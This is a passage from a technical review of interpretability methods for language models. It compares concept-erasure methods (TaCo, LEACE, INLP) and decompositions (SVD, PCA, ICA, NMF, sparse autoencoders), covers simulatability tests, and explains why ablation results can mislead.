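Jourdan and colleagues tested the edited activations with two kinds of classifier. Against logistic regression, which is linear, LEACE and RLACE hid gender best, and *TaCo* with PCA came close to INLP. A two-layer network could still predict gender from activations that LEACE or RLACE had edited, but *TaCo* with SVD or PCA lowered its accuracy on gender considerably, with little loss of accuracy on occupation. A third variant of *TaCo* did worse than these two against both classifiers. It used independent component analysis (ICA),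 which looks for statistically independent scores and doesn't require perpendicular directions.

Unlike LEACE, *TaCo* also uses the occupation labels to decide what to keep. SPLINCE, the method from *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, extends linear erasure to use both labels. It removes all covariance with the sensitive label and leaves the covariance with the task label unchanged. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, gender covaries only with the first, and occupation covaries equally with both. LEACE turns $(a_1, a_2)$ into $(0, a_2)$, which loses the first coordinate's covariance with occupation. SPLINCE turns it into $(a_2, a_2)$, which restores that covariance by copying the second coordinate into the first. This can help a frozen head that uses both coordinates. A retrained head gains no information, since both versions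 depend only on $a_2$.

### Why PCA components were harder to read

Jourdan and colleagues conclude in the revision that PCA is the best decomposition for *TaCo*, because it erased gender slightly better than SVD where occupation accuracy was largely unaffected. In the thesis, SVD was slightly ahead in that range, and PCA was ahead only where occupation accuracy had already dropped. The difference between the two methods is too small to justify choosing one over the other, since it changes sign between versions.

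The more puzzling finding is that they could interpret the SVD components but found no coherent themes in the PCA components. The two methods differ only in centring, and centring made the components of the shifted biographies easier to read.

The word-masking step can't be the cause, because a word's influence is the difference between two scores on the same direction, so the average cancels out. Either the directions changed or the judgment of readability changed.

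When singular values are close, a small change in the data can change the directions a lot. Suppose the four biographies had scores of ±5 on both the gender and the occupation component. Every direction in the plane would then have the same sum of squares, and SVD could return any perpendicular pair. One valid direction lies halfway between the two components, where the woman nurse scores about 7, the man surgeon about −7, and the other two biographies 0. This direction mixes gender and occupation, so it would be hard to read as a single theme. But it and its perpendicular partner span the same plane as the original pair, so keeping or deleting both has the same effect on every prediction. Erasure after many deletions depends mainly on the space that the remaining components span, while readability depends on where the axes fall within that space. This could explain why SVD and PCA gave similar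 accuracy curves but such different components.

Alternatively, the directions may have hardly changed and the interpretation may be unreliable, which would not be surprising when themes are drawn by eye from a few highlighted texts. Computing the dot product of every SVD direction with every PCA direction would test this directly. If each SVD direction has a PCA match with a dot product near 1 or −1, the two sets are practically the same, and readable names for only one of them are little evidence about the model. If there are no such matches, the names depend on a preprocessing choice that has nothing to do with how the model works. Neither result would justify treating a readable component as the model's own concept of gender.

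### Can a classifier recover what was removed?

Jourdan and colleagues claim that no model can recover the information their method removes, because the method deletes it instead of hiding it from linear classifiers. The thesis bases this claim on the components being "independent of each other", while the revision bases it on their being orthogonal. Independence and orthogonality are different properties, and a third property, weaker than independence, lies between them.

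- Two directions are orthogonal if $v_1 \cdot v_2 = 0$. SVD always ensures this.
- Two scores are uncorrelated if $\mathrm{Cov}(s_1, s_2) = 0$. SVD ensures this on centred activations. Without centring, it only makes the products $s_1 s_2$ add up to zero, which leaves a covariance of $-\bar s_1 \bar s_2$.
- Two scores are independent if knowing one tells you nothing about the other, so that $\mathrm{Cov}(f(s_1), g(s_2)) = 0$ for every pair of functions $f$ and $g$ for which it is defined. SVD doesn't ensure this at all.

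Take four texts with these scores.

| Text | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |

Both columns average zero, and the products −3, 1.5, −1.5 and 3 add up to zero, so this is a legitimate result of SVD on centred data. After component 1 is deleted, a remaining score of 1.5 means the deleted score was 2 or −2, and a remaining score of −1.5 means it was 1 or −1. The magnitude of the deleted score can therefore still be recovered, but its sign cannot. The covariance between $s_1^2$ and $s_2$ is 2.25, which a check of ordinary correlations would miss. If the four texts are equally likely, the score on component 1 carries two bits of information, and one of them survives the deletion.

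Suppose texts 1 and 4 are about women and texts 2 and 3 are about men. If we delete component 1, gender can still be read perfectly from component 2. LEACE would instead remove component 2, because only that component covaries with gender, and keep component 1, where both genders average zero. A logistic regression fitted to component 1 would give it no weight, but a network that can respond to magnitude would classify every text correctly. The two-layer network revealed this weakness in LEACE, and deleting SVD components one at a time has the same weakness. *TaCo* has to delete both components to erase gender here.

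Deleting a component can't add information about gender to the activations, and on centred data no linear function of the remaining scores predicts the deleted score better than its average does. But the other components may still predict gender well. In the RoBERTa results, a new network still reached 82.3% after component 1 was deleted.

Making the components independent of each other wouldn't solve the problem either. ICA, which looks for independent components, was the least effective variant. Even if the scores were fully independent, several of them could each help predict gender, and removing one would leave the rest. The remaining activations as a whole need to be independent of the gender label.

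Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, target that property directly. They minimise HSIC, a measure of dependence that extends covariance to a rich family of non-linear functions and, if that family is suitably chosen, is zero only when the variables are independent. They also use a stricter test, running several non-linear classifiers on the edited activations and reporting the most accurate. On the same biographies, the best earlier method in their comparison still left gender accuracy 14 points above chance for a BERT model fine-tuned on the task, and about 8 points above chance for one that wasn't.

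A test with one classifier gives only a lower limit on what remains. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) observes that after an edit removes the easiest signal, a newly trained network can find another. Its method therefore retrains its network from scratch at intervals and keeps editing. Applying this method on top of INLP and LEACE reduced the remaining leakage. Jourdan and colleagues train a new network after each deletion, which is good practice, but they always use the same small architecture.

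Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove that an encoder removes all of a concept and nothing else if its output is independent of the concept and a decoder can rebuild the original activation from that output plus the concept label. Real training only approaches these conditions, and the proof also assumes that the concept is independent of everything worth keeping, but gender and occupation aren't independent. On BERT activations, their method reduced gender accuracy to about 56%, roughly chance, and kept occupation accuracy at about 74%. These figures aren't comparable with the 86% in *TaCo*, because their BERT had not been trained on occupations. They list *TaCo* among the non-linear methods that offer limited guarantees, but neither they nor Akbari and colleagues include it in their experiments.

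### Cutting 768 dimensions to 20

The comparison with other erasure methods is also hard to interpret, because *TaCo* discards 748 of RoBERTa's 768 dimensions before deleting its first component, while the other methods start from the full activations.

| Method | Dimensions removed | Dimensions left |
|---|---|---|
| *TaCo* | 748 by truncation, then 1 to 19 | 19 to 1 |
| INLP | 200 to 750 | 568 to 18 |
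| RLACE | 1 to 500 | 767 to 268 |
| LEACE | 1 | 767 |

A network trained to predict gender can use 767 dimensions after LEACE and at most 19 after *TaCo*. Some of *TaCo*'s advantage against non-linear classifiers may therefore come from truncation, and any method might do better if it began by discarding 97% of the dimensions. Truncation also does unusually little harm to occupation prediction here, because training on occupations organises the last layer around them, so the 20 leading components keep most of what the occupation head uses. It would probably do more harm in a model without that training.

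The RoBERTa figures limit how much truncation can explain. The thesis describes the 96% baseline as the case with no components deleted. If that case uses the 20 components rather than the full activations, truncation left gender almost fully readable, and removing component 1 alone caused the fall to 82.3%. But the revision defines its baseline as the unmodified model, and a fall measured from that baseline would include the effect of truncation.

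The comparison with INLP is the closest to even, because INLP leaves 18 dimensions after removing 750. But it removes whatever predicts gender without trying to keep the directions that matter for occupation, so its occupation accuracy can fall for a reason that has little to do with erasure.

A fair test would start every method from the same activations, truncated to 20 components. The experimenter would measure gender and occupation accuracy on these activations before any erasure, then apply INLP, RLACE, LEACE and *TaCo* to them. If a two-layer network could still predict gender after LEACE, *TaCo*'s advantage would come from how it chooses components; otherwise, much of it would come from truncation.

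## SVD compared with other ways of finding concepts

In *TaCo*, Jourdan and colleagues judged SVD, PCA and ICA mainly by how well each erased gender. An analyst who wants to understand a model has other criteria, such as whether the components stay the same on new data and help predict what the model will do. No method rebuilds activations better than SVD with the same number of components, but SVD and PCA have mostly done badly on these two criteria.

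### One factorisation, five constraints

Fel and colleagues describe the methods they list as versions of one problem. Each method looks for directions $V$ and coefficients $U$ that bring $UV^{\mathsf T}$ as close as possible to $A$, under its own constraint. ICA isn't on their list, but it fits the same form because it also reconstructs activations linearly.

| Method | Constraint |
|---|---|
| SVD and PCA | The directions are perpendicular, $V^{\mathsf T}V = I$ |
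| k-means | Each row of $U$ has a single 1, and every other entry is 0 |
| NMF | $U$ and $V$ contain no negative numbers |
| ICA | The columns of $U$ are as close to statistically independent as possible |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | A small network computes $U$ from $A$, with at most $K$ nonzero entries per row |

To see how much the constraint matters, suppose a layer has three coordinates, surgery adds (2, 2, 0) to a biography's activations, and teaching adds (0, 2, 2).

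| Biography | Activations | SVD scores | NMF coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | (2, 2, 0) | 2.4, 1.4 | 2, 0 |
| Teacher | (0, 2, 2) | 2.4, −1.4 | 0, 2 |
| Surgeon who teaches | (2, 4, 2) | 4.9, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Photographer | (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both methods rebuild the table exactly from two components, but the components differ. The first SVD direction, $(1, 2, 1)/\sqrt{6}$, measures the total amount of surgery and teaching in a biography. The second, $(1, 0, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, measures surgery minus teaching. The surgeon who teaches scores 0 on the second direction because the surgery and teaching parts cancel, and the photographer also scores 0.

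Requiring perpendicular directions doesn't make the fit worse. Any space spanned by $r$ directions can also be spanned by perpendicular ones, so SVD can still choose the best-fitting space. The constraint only affects which axes SVD uses within that space, and those axes needn't match the parts that make up the activations.

NMF rules out cancellation. In the example, its only exact solution with two components has, up to scale, the directions (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), so it recovers surgery and teaching. These directions overlap, which SVD would not allow. Real tables often have several NMF solutions that fit about equally well, so the result can depend on where the algorithm starts. A variant called semi-NMF works on activations with negative values because it allows negative numbers in the directions but not in the coefficients.

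In k-means, each text belongs to one cluster, and the cluster's average replaces the text's activations. This keeps the rebuilt activations close to real ones, but it can't represent combinations of concepts. With four clusters, the surgeon who teaches gets a separate cluster, and nothing in $U$ connects it to the surgeon or the teacher.

ICA can be understood as a further step after PCA. Once the four biographies are centred, their PCA scores form a diamond, with the surgeon and the teacher at opposite ends of one axis and the other two biographies at opposite ends of the other. The scores are uncorrelated but not independent, since any biography with a nonzero score on one component has a score of 0 on the other. ICA rescales the components to equal variance and rotates the axes by 45 degrees, which turns the diamond into a square. One axis now measures surgery and the other measures teaching,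 and a biography's score on one doesn't help predict its score on the other. This only works if the scores don't follow a bell curve, because independent bell-curve scores of equal variance stay independent under any rotation, so ICA can't identify one rotation as better than another.

The usual ICA routine first reduces the data to $r$ principal components and then changes the axes within that space, so it rebuilds activations exactly as well as PCA does with the same $r$. Because both methods keep the same information, any difference between their results comes from the choice of axes.

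A sparse autoencoder can have more directions than the layer has coordinates, so it can give separate directions to many overlapping concepts, as long as few of them are active at once. The limit $K$ affects what counts as a concept. With $K = 2$, the surgery and teaching directions are enough for the example. With $K = 1$, the autoencoder needs a third direction, (1, 2, 1), for the surgeon who teaches, so the combination becomes a separate concept.

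### Reconstruction and stability in image models

Fel and colleagues compared PCA, k-means and NMF on the last layer of three image classifiers, using ten classes with 16,000 images each. To measure stability, they ran each method on different subsets of 1,000 images, paired the resulting directions as closely as possible and measured how much the pairs differed. These are the results for the classifier ResNet50. Lower is better in every row except the second, where more zeros mean each image involves fewer components.

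| | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Share of coefficients equal to zero | 0 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Instability across subsets | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Difference between the real and rebuilt distributions | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance of rebuilt activations from the nearest real ones | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

PCA reconstructs the activations best, as the Eckart–Young theorem guarantees, but NMF is only slightly worse. The two methods differ much more in stability. The other two classifiers show the same pattern, with instability of 0.41 and 0.43 for PCA and 0.17 and 0.16 for NMF. Fel and colleagues warn that PCA's instability could undermine confidence in the components it extracts.

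The comparison probably exaggerates how unstable PCA is. NMF directions have no negative entries, so even unrelated ones point in broadly similar directions. Two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, while two random directions with mixed signs have a similarity near 0. NMF and k-means therefore have an advantage on any measure based on cosines. A fairer test would compare each method's score with its score on shuffled data.

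Second, Fel and colleagues decomposed each class separately. They note that perpendicular directions may fit a single class's activations poorly and make more sense when the analyst studies all classes at once, as *TaCo* does. Still, the gap is wide enough that anyone using SVD should repeat the decomposition on a second sample before naming components.

### ConSim: can a reader predict the classifier?

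A useful explanation of a classifier should help someone predict its outputs, including its mistakes, a property researchers call simulatability. Testing this on people is expensive, so *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models to read the explanations instead. Jourdan, who led *TaCo*, also co-wrote *ConSim*, so its poor results for SVD don't come from a rival group.

For each classifier, the procedure was as follows:

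1. Decompose the activations that feed the final classification step. The number of components ranged from 3 to 500, and the researchers chose it separately for each method and dataset using extra samples.
2. Label each component with the five words that score highest on it and, if the method allows negative scores, the five that score lowest.
3. Show the simulator (the language model acting as the reader) these labels and the important components for each class. Most prompts also included 20 texts with the classifier's predictions.
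4. Ask the simulator to predict the classifier's output on 20 new texts, without any explanation of those texts.

The classifier had got half of the texts wrong, so a simulator that always gave the correct answer would score only 50%. Some prompts also replaced class names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", so that the simulator had to work out what each class meant.

The tests used four datasets: a version of the biographies with ten occupations, two sets of film reviews, and tweets labelled by emotion. They used five models: DistilBERT, T5, Llama-3-8B, and versions of DistilBERT and T5 that the researchers had retrained to produce only non-negative activations, so that NMF would work. The researchers ran about 24,000 settings with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator, for around $7.

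The table compares each method to a baseline with no explanation. Changes are in percentage points of accuracy at predicting the classifier's outputs, and ties count as half a win. "Neurons" means treating each coordinate of the activations as a component.

| Source of the components | Average change | Standard deviation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | +7.6 | 14.6 | 65% |
| SAE | +3.9 | 12.9 | 57% |
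| ICA | +3.5 | 12.7 | 57% |
| Neurons | +2.1 | 12.7 | 53% |
| PCA | −1.8 | 11.9 | 47% |
| SVD | −2.8 | 12.1 | 44% |

NMF ranked first overall, SAE and ICA tied for second, and PCA and SVD ranked below giving no explanation. In direct comparisons, NMF beat SVD 68% of the time and by 9.9 points on average, with a standard deviation of 16.4 between settings. The averages are fairly precise because there were thousands of settings, but SVD still did better than NMF in a good share of individual cases.

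PCA beat SVD by only 1.0 point, so centring made little difference here. In *TaCo*, Jourdan and colleagues found SVD components readable and PCA components unreadable, but these results show no sign of that contrast.

#### How far the ranking generalises

The comparisons with NMF cover only the two retrained models, because NMF couldn't run on the others. On the retrained models, NMF beat plain neurons by only 1.0 point on average, and neurons ranked first on the retrained DistilBERT. Much of NMF's success may therefore come from the retraining, which made the neurons easier to use. On a model with ordinary activations, the relevant comparisons for SVD are with ICA and SAEs, which beat it by 6.1 and 6.6 points.

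The finding that SVD is worse than no explanation also depends on the setting. On the biographies, SVD ranked second to last, just above no explanation, but it ranked below no explanation on the film reviews and tweets. The researchers also repeated part of the study with two other simulators, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using the biographies, the tweets and the two retrained models. SVD was level with no explanation under Flash and 2.9 points better under Pro. NMF still ranked first with both, ahead of SVD by 14.3 and 12.8 points respectively. It is therefore much safer to conclude that SVD explanations help less than those from NMF, ICA or SAEs than that they do harm.

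#### Why SVD did badly

Poché and colleagues think NMF and SAEs do well because their coefficients are non-negative and sparse, so each text involves only a few components. SVD and PCA instead pack the information from all the texts into as few dimensions as possible. Of the eleven measures compared with simulatability, the share of components active on a typical text had the strongest rank correlation, at −0.62, which supports the point about sparsity. Measures of how faithfully the components preserved the activations or outputs had positive but weaker correlations, from 0.28 to 0.46.

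However, this explanation doesn't obviously cover ICA, which beat PCA by 5.2 points even though its scores can be negative and are almost never exactly zero. With the same number of components, the two methods keep the same information, so ICA's advantage most likely comes from its choice of axes. (The numbers of components could differ in *ConSim*, which may explain part of the gap.) ICA chooses axes whose scores are far from a bell curve. In practice, these scores are often near zero for most texts and large for a few, which makes them sparse in a looser sense.

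The way *ConSim* measures importance may also put SVD at a disadvantage. It averages gradient × input over the texts in a class. With a linear head, gradient × input matches the effect of removal exactly for each text, but positive and negative effects can cancel in the average, as in the Inception V3 study. An SVD component can therefore look unimportant for the surgeon class even if it affects every text in that class. NMF coefficients are never negative, so a component's contributions to a class's logit all have the same sign and cannot cancel. Because the prompts leave out components whose share of importance is below 5% for every class, they may omit some SVD components that matter.

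The labels are another limitation. They are lists of single words, which work poorly for components that depend on context. A component is also harder to simulate when it has two lists of words and counts against a class. The researchers tried a second kind of label, matching components to ideas proposed by a language model, but it usually did worse than the word lists. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that people would rank the methods in the same order, and that their SAE may have been underrated because it lacked recent improvements.

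#### A replication that questions the test

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues repeated the experiments with new classifiers, six datasets, semi-NMF in place of NMF, and Qwen-3.5-9B as the main simulator. With prompts reconstructed from the original study, the SAE, ICA and semi-NMF again scored higher than the no-explanation baseline, and PCA and SVD again ranked near the bottom.

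When the simulator was given the class names, the SAE ranked first, but its average lead over the other methods, including SVD and raw neurons, was only 1.3 to 1.8 points. The only other statistically significant difference was ICA's lead over SVD.

The reason seems to be that simulators mostly classify the texts themselves. On several datasets, a simulator that was given only the task and the class names predicted the classifier's output more than 70% of the time. The classifier had misclassified half of the texts, so the simulator must have made the same mistake on at least 40% of those. On one set of film reviews, the simulator gave the correct label over 90% of the time, so it matched the classifier on only about half of the texts, with or without an explanation.

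The explanations mattered little to the average score, which was 71.2% with either SAE or SVD components. For example, when the choice was between dentist, physician and surgeon, the label of the SAE's main component for dentists included "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". SVD produced a component about professors and scholarship that counted against dentists, and no component for surgeons.

Hiding the class names separates the methods more clearly, but it also lets an explanation score well just by revealing those names. Poché and colleagues added a baseline whose "concepts" are only the class names. It gives the simulator the meaning of each label, such as "surgeon" for Class_0, but no information about how the classifier works. This baseline scored higher than every real method, 2.2 points above the SAE and 13.8 points above giving no explanation.

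This changes what the original ranking means, because *ConSim* also found clear benefits from explanations only when the class names were hidden. Explanations changed the scores of its three best methods by −0.5 to +1.7 points with real names and by +4.4 to +15.0 points with hidden ones. A method can do well on the hidden-name test by producing components that each correspond to one class. SVD components tend to contrast several classes at once, so their word lists are less useful for working out the hidden names. The two studies are good evidence that SVD components are harder to turn into short descriptions of classes, but much weaker evidence about which method best captures how a classifier reaches its decisions.

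### Newer tests without SVD

Three newer studies compare ways of finding concepts in language models, but none of them includes SVD or PCA among the methods it tests.

| Study | Proposed or tested method | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* | ClassifSAE | Standard SAE, ICA, ConceptSHAP, HI-Concept |
| *Concept Component Analysis* | ConCA | Three kinds of SAE |
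| *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* | SAEs | The model's own neurons |

*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) trains a sparse autoencoder together with a small classifier that copies the language model's predictions. This concentrates the information relevant to the task in a few components. The paper's results for ICA give some idea of how PCA would have done, since the two methods normally keep the same information.

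One comparison used news articles and four Pythia models, with 20 components for each model. Rebuilding the activations from the ICA components left the model's prediction unchanged for 98.4% to 99.6% of texts, and no other method did better on any model. If the researchers used the standard ICA routine, 20 principal components would have given exactly the same result.

ICA did much worse than ClassifSAE when Le Bail and colleagues removed components one at a time. Removing an ICA component changed the predicted label for only 2–3% of the texts on which it was active, compared with 10–33% for ClassifSAE. This measure puts ICA at a disadvantage because an ICA component is active on every text, so its average includes many texts where it has little influence. The average for a ClassifSAE component covers only the texts where it is active, which were about 10% of the total. SVD components would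 have the same disadvantage as ICA components.

The measure of interpretability in this study can't assess components that every text activates. It computes the average similarity of the texts that activate a component. Every text activates every ICA component, so the result is the average similarity of all the texts. This explains why ICA scored 0.056 on all four models. SVD would get about the same score whatever its components meant. A fair version of the test would use only the texts at one end of each component.

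*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to prefer axes other than SVD's. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a language model's activations are approximately a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of human-interpretable concepts given the text. Its method, ConCA, tries to undo this mixing. The theorem doesn't require the concepts' directions to be perpendicular. If it describes real models well, SVD directions will usually be mixtures of concepts, as in the example of the surgeon who teaches.

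To test the method, Liu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on pairs of texts that differ in a single concept, and correlated the classifiers' outputs with the components. The best version of ConCA reached average correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for the SAEs. When they used the components to classify texts from 113 datasets with few training examples, ConCA often did better than the SAEs, but the differences were not statistically significant.

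Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) focus on removal in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. They suppressed concepts such as "sports" or "noun" in two language models, through either the models' own neurons or SAE components. A good intervention lowers accuracy on the target concept without affecting the others.

The benefit of SAEs depended on how the researchers removed the concept. Setting the relevant units to zero worked better with SAE components than with neurons in only 19 of 40 comparisons, which is no better than chance. SAE components did better in 38 of 40 comparisons with a more selective method. This method estimates the probability that a unit's current value came from a text with the target concept and reduces the value in proportion, so a unit with a probability of 0.9 keeps a tenth of its value.

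Removing an SVD component resembles the first method because it sets the component's score to zero on every text. Fereidouni and colleagues compared SAEs with neurons, so their results don't show whether SAEs would also beat SVD. But an analyst could apply the selective method to SVD scores too, and this might damage other concepts less than removing the whole component.

### Where SVD is still the better choice

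SVD is the natural choice when the goal is to preserve as much of the activations as possible with few components. It also takes little compute, because the analyst doesn't have to train anything and scoring a new text takes one dot product instead of the optimisation that NMF requires. In *ConSim*, each SAE needed up to 100,000 training steps and was sensitive to its settings. Some runs of NMF and ICA with many components didn't finish in the time allowed.

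SVD also lets the analyst keep more or fewer components without changing the rest, barring numerical problems like those Jourdan saw with DistilBERT. With the other methods, asking for more components can change all of them, so a label from one run may not apply to the next.

Perpendicular directions also make removal simpler. In the example of the surgeon who teaches, suppose we remove NMF's surgery direction by subtracting the part of each activation that lies along it, as we would with SVD. The teacher's activations change from (0, 2, 2) to (−1, 1, 2), even though the teacher has no surgery component, because the two directions overlap. With NMF, the analyst should set the surgery coefficient to zero and rebuild the activations, which leaves the teacher unchanged. With a truncated SVD, both procedures change the rebuilt activations in the same way.

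An analyst can combine methods, for example by using PCA to decide which space to keep and then running ICA within it to get axes that may be easier to label. The ICA step loses no information, but it changes the importance of each component, so the analyst has to repeat the removal tests on the new axes.

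## When a drop in performance misleads

Performance can fall after a component is removed even if the component doesn't matter, because the edit can do damage that has little to do with it. Performance can also hold steady when the model normally relies on the component, because the model can work around the loss. Most of the evidence comes from removing neurons, whole layers or attention heads (the units of a layer that move information between tokens, unrelated to the output head). Removing an SVD component is the same kind of edit, so it has the same problems.

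### Replacement values

An analyst who removes a component has to put something in its place, and the replacement can itself lower performance. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion from spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information that the original value carried about the text, and only this loss is evidence that the component is important. Spoofing is the effect of the new value itself, which can make the model process the text as if it were a different one, or produce combinations of activations that never occurred in training.

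The usual replacements are zero, the average, and a resampled value taken from another text picked at random. None of the three depends on the text being processed, so they all delete the same information, and any difference in the damage they do is due to spoofing. In the running example, setting the occupation component to its average of zero raises the log loss from 0.116 to 0.813. Resampling raises it to 1.366, because half the time a nurse gets a surgeon's score or the reverse. Accuracy is 50% with both replacements.

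Li and Janson propose using the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[L(f_a(x),\, f(x))\bigr],$$

where $f_a(x)$ is the model's output on text $x$ with the value set to $a$, and $L$ measures how far this is from the original output $f(x)$. They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the text does less damage on average. The expected damage from a random value is an average over the constants it might turn out to be, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member.

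The comparison used GPT-2 Small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". The table covers attention heads and MLP blocks (the other main part of each layer). Its last column compares each method's ranking with the ranking from counterfactual replacement, which replaces a component's value with its value on the same sentence with different names.

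| Replacement | Damage from the optimal value as a share of the damage from this one (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11% | 0.59 |
| Resampled | 18% | 0.83 |
| Average | 33% | 0.83 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.91 |

For a typical part of the model, at least 89% of the damage from zeroing came from spoofing. Some spoofing may remain even when the optimal value is used instead of zero, since any value may carry some information about the text.

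Finding the optimal value for a whole attention head takes training. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the average value and runs up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent. Finding it for an SVD component is much easier, because the component's score is a single number and the analyst can try a range of values.

Replacing a component's score with its average often works well, but not always. All four biographies score 5 or −5 on the gender component, so the average score, 0, never occurs. Suppose the head also has a non-linear part that switches on only when this score is between −3 and 3, and then always predicts "surgeon". Setting every score to 0 triggers this part, and the head misclassifies both nurses. Setting every score to 5 deletes the same information and leaves all four predictions correct.

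Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on one scale. They pair each text with a partner of the opposite class, such as a true statement with a false version of it. If a neuron has the value $a$ on the text and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$, then replacing $a$ with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(v-m)}{a-a'}.$$

A dose of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the difference between the two classes, and −1 swaps in the partner's value. Suppose the neuron is at 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Zeroing it is a dose of −3 on the true statement, which takes it well past the false statement's value. On the false statement it is a dose of +3, which strengthens the original signal. Zeroing therefore pushes both statements towards "false", and neither gets the dose of 0 that would remove the difference. When the two values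 are close together, even replacing the neuron's value with its average over the dataset can be a very large dose.

An analyst can check whether a drop is misleading by trying several replacement values for the component's score. If performance falls steadily as the score moves towards its average, the model probably uses the component. A drop that appears only at scores no text produces is probably due to spoofing.

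### Random directions and restored labels

Even with a sensible replacement value, a drop in performance may only show that the model is sensitive to edits in general. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) introduced two controls for this in *Amnesic Probing*. They used INLP, one of the erasure methods compared with *TaCo*, to remove properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations, then measured how much worse the model became at predicting words.

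The first control was to remove the same number of random directions. If this lowers performance as much, the original drop is not evidence that the chosen directions are special.

Removing a random direction is too easy a control for SVD components to pass. In a 768-dimensional space, a random direction holds on average 1/768 of the variance, or 0.13%. A component with 20% of the variance holds about 150 times as much, so removing it is a much larger edit. To correct for this, Xu rescales each random change, document by document, to the length of the change being tested. Another option is to compare the component with others of similar variance by removing those too.

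The second control tests selectivity, meaning whether the procedure removed only the intended property. Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct value of the property as an extra input and retrained the final prediction layer. Suppose removing a supposed gender component lowers a model's accuracy at predicting the next word from 60% to 50%. If accuracy returns to 60% once the model receives each person's gender, the loss of gender information is enough to explain the drop. If it only reaches 52%, the component also carried other information that the model needed. A full recovery doesn't prove selectivity, because the retrained layer may have learned to do without other information that the removal destroyed.

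### Removing language from multilingual models

Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Accuracy* how much the choice of control matters. They studied four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using maths problems translated into eleven languages. To find language directions, they averaged the activations for each language, applied SVD to the eleven averages and kept ten directions. They then removed these directions at one layer and tested whether logistic regression could still identify the language.

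The table shows the accuracy of frozen classifiers, which had been perfect before removal. Guessing would get about 9%. The high-variance directions come from a PCA that used no language labels.

| Model | Language directions removed | High-variance directions removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 36.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 18.6% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 29.1% | 100% |
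| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 99.2% | 100% |

Removing ordinary high-variance directions did about as much damage as removing the SVD directions, and in two models slightly more. With only the random control, the first three rows would look like strong evidence that the SVD had isolated language.

The language information also survived. Retrained classifiers scored above 99.7% in every setting, including some with 100 directions removed. This fits the researchers' finding that, on problems from a second dataset, the ten directions accounted for only 24% to 45% of the difference between translations of the same problem at the layers where they captured least. The large drops in three models therefore show that the original classifiers used the removed directions, and the small drop in R1-Distill shows that its classifier relied mostly on others.

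The edited activations went only to the classifiers, so these results don't show whether the models themselves use the directions. Punglia and colleagues tested that separately by editing Qwen2.5's activations while it processed each prompt, but not while it generated the answer. Most of the edits weakened the language directions in the middle layers and strengthened them in later ones. The edit that raised accuracy most increased it from 62.8% to 65.8%, but reduced the share of answers in the language of the question from 99.8% to 80.6%. The share of answers that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%.

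A gain can mislead as easily as a drop if the measure covers only part of the task. Switching the worked examples in the prompt to Chinese, without editing the activations, raised Qwen2.5's accuracy by 3.4 points across nine other languages but cut the share of answers in the right language by 95 points.

### Later layers that compensate

A small drop in performance can mislead because later layers respond to the edit. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the direct effect of removing something, which is the change in the output when everything else stays at its original value, from the total effect, which also includes the responses of later layers. An ordinary removal experiment measures the total effect.

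"The Hydra Effect" replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts. A later attention layer often then added more to the logit of the model's preferred token. Late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. Replacing a layer that directly added 1.0 to the logit would therefore lower it by only about 0.3.

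Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found self-repair when they removed single attention heads on ordinary text. The amount of repair varied so much between tokens that no fixed correction would work. On some tokens, later components more than made up for the loss, and the model did better without the head.

They estimate that perhaps 30% of the repair comes from normalisation, which divides the final activation by a scale factor proportional to its length. If the factor changes from $S$ to $S'$, the logit changes by

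$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\text{direct}}.$$

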